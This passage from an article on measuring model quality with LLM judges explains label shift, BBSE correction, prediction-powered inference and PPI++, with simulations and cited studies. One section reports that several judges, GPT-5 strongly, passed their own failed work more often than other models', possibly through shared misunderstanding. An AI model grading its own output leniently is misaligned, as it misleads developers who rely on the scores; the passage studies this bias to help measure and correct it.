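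### Do the error rates carry over to a new model?

Reusing old labels for a new model assumes label shift. The share of good answers may change, but the judge must pass the same fraction of good answers as it did in the labelled set, and the same fraction of bad ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that differences in length, style or type of prompt could break this assumption.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which the correction failed badly. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice biology questions, and a judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning with the final answer removed. The judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and its raw score was 69.9%, but correcting that score with Qwen's error rates lowered it to 24.4%. Gemma was 4.8 points more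 accurate than Qwen, yet the corrected scores put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Part of the problem may be that the judge assessed the reasoning while true accuracy depended only on the final answer, so the judge could reject the reasoning behind a correct answer.

On mathematics questions, the judge's overall quality did not differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two were practically tied. Reusing a correction can therefore give a wrong result even when a check finds no significant difference in the judge's quality.

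A judge may also be more lenient towards its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program can check. On programming problems, eight of twelve judges were significantly more likely to pass failed work if it was their own than if it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so. This ratio can be large when a judge rarely makes mistakes on other models' work, and GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall. The cause may not be favouritism, since a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code may misunderstand it again when grading. On an instruction-following test, only two judges showed a significant effect.

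The error in the corrected rate grows with the share of bad answers. If the judge in the example passes 30% of its own bad answers instead of 20%, the corrected rate is 65.7% when the true rate is 60%, and 31.4% when the true rate is 20%.

The evidence on self-preference is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers but Llama 3 8B did the opposite. *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern, and *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference for a judge's own family of models. A developer therefore has to measure the effect for each judge and task.

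Style can also affect a judge's grades. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible judges were to irrelevant features such as length. The susceptibility rate for length was 66% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 31% for o4-mini and 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all older models. Removing the influence of length doesn't always improve the grades, because longer answers are sometimes better. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that removing it made the best summaries harder to pick out in a set where length was correlated with quality.

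The problem may be larger for agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of web-browsing agents whose work experts had graded. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps would therefore get a lower score for the same success rate. Correcting each agent's score with the judges' error rates on the other agents gave errors between −18.6 and +9.7 points.

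One could use separate error rates for short and long runs, as BBSE did for smokers and non-smokers, but this quickly requires many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated runs with 48 combinations of length, task type and amount of tool use. The share of new runs belonging to a combination with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures was only 21% with 600 labels and rose to 80% with 4,800.

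### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids the assumption by having people grade a random sample of the new model's own answers. It measures how far the judge's pass rate is from theirs on that sample, and subtracts the difference from the judge's pass rate on the remaining answers:

estimate = judge's pass rate − average of (judge's grade − human grade) over the sample

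Ignoring sampling noise, the judge in the example passes 62% of the sample and people pass 60%, so PPI subtracts 2 points from 62%. For the weaker model, it subtracts 14 points from 34%. PPI would still work if the judge were more lenient towards one of these models, because the judge's and people's pass rates would differ more in that model's sample.

The labelled answers must come from the new model, however. Applying the stronger model's 2-point difference to the weaker one would give 32% instead of 20%, even though the judge's error rates are the same for both. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, PPI became biased when the labelled set had a different share of good answers, while the BBSE correction did not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found a similar contrast with its own method, which uses labelled answers to learn what quality each judge score indicates. As the share of good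 answers in the labelled set varied from 30% to 70%, the BBSE correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while the other method's reached 14.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (PPI, 2023) includes a version for label shift that uses the confusion matrix, as BBSE does. Fiedler proves that PPI++, a more flexible version of PPI, becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction if one adapts it to use labels from a different model, so the important difference between the methods is where the labels come from.

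PPI++ starts from the human grades and decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is lower for a less accurate judge.

### Which method gives the narrower interval?

The next table shows 95% margins of error for the example, in percentage points, calculated from the large-sample variance formulas. In each case, the judge has graded 1,000 new answers that have no human labels.

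| Method and labels | 60% of answers good | 20% of answers good |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone, 100 new answers | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| BBSE correction, 100 new answers | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| PPI, 100 new answers | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| PPI++, 100 new answers | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| BBSE correction, 2,000 old answers, half of them good | 4.8 | 5.1 |

When the labels are a random sample of the new answers, PPI++ is the best choice. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in that case even ordinary PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than the correction, unless the judge is perfect. For pass/fail grades, PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve without further assumptions.

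The difference is largest for poor judges. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a judge that was right 60% of the time gave corrected intervals about 10 times as wide as those from PPI++. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the 414 to 494 votes per pair as labels. The correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which is almost useless for a win rate. Ordinary PPI gave intervals 35 to 44 points wide. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as intended.

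These comparisons give both methods the same labels, so they don't show the advantage the correction gets from being able to use a large set of old labels. In the table, 2,000 old labels give the narrowest interval, and PPI++ would need about 240 new labels to match it for the stronger model. But the narrow interval is valid only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new model's answers. If the judge passed 30% of the new model's bad answers instead of 20%, the interval would miss the true rate of 60% about two-thirds of the time.

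Ameur and colleagues compared separate corrections with a method related to prediction-powered inference in the simulation with 48 combinations. The corrections had an average error of 7.7 points even with 4,800 old labels. Grading a random 12% of the new runs kept the error at about 2 points.

The judge saves more human labeling when its grades follow the human ones more closely. In simulations, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that 500 human labels plus 1,000 judged answers were worth about 1,100 human labels when the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones was 0.9, but only about 500 when it was 0.1.

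PPI++'s interval can still miss the true value in a particular sample. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7, when the actual lead was 4.8. Its other biology estimates were also too high, but they used the same set of labelled questions, so the errors may all come from one unrepresentative sample.

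Fiedler also points out that checking whether the error rates carry over to each new model requires labels for some of that model's answers. If those answers are sampled at random, a developer can also use the labels in PPI++.
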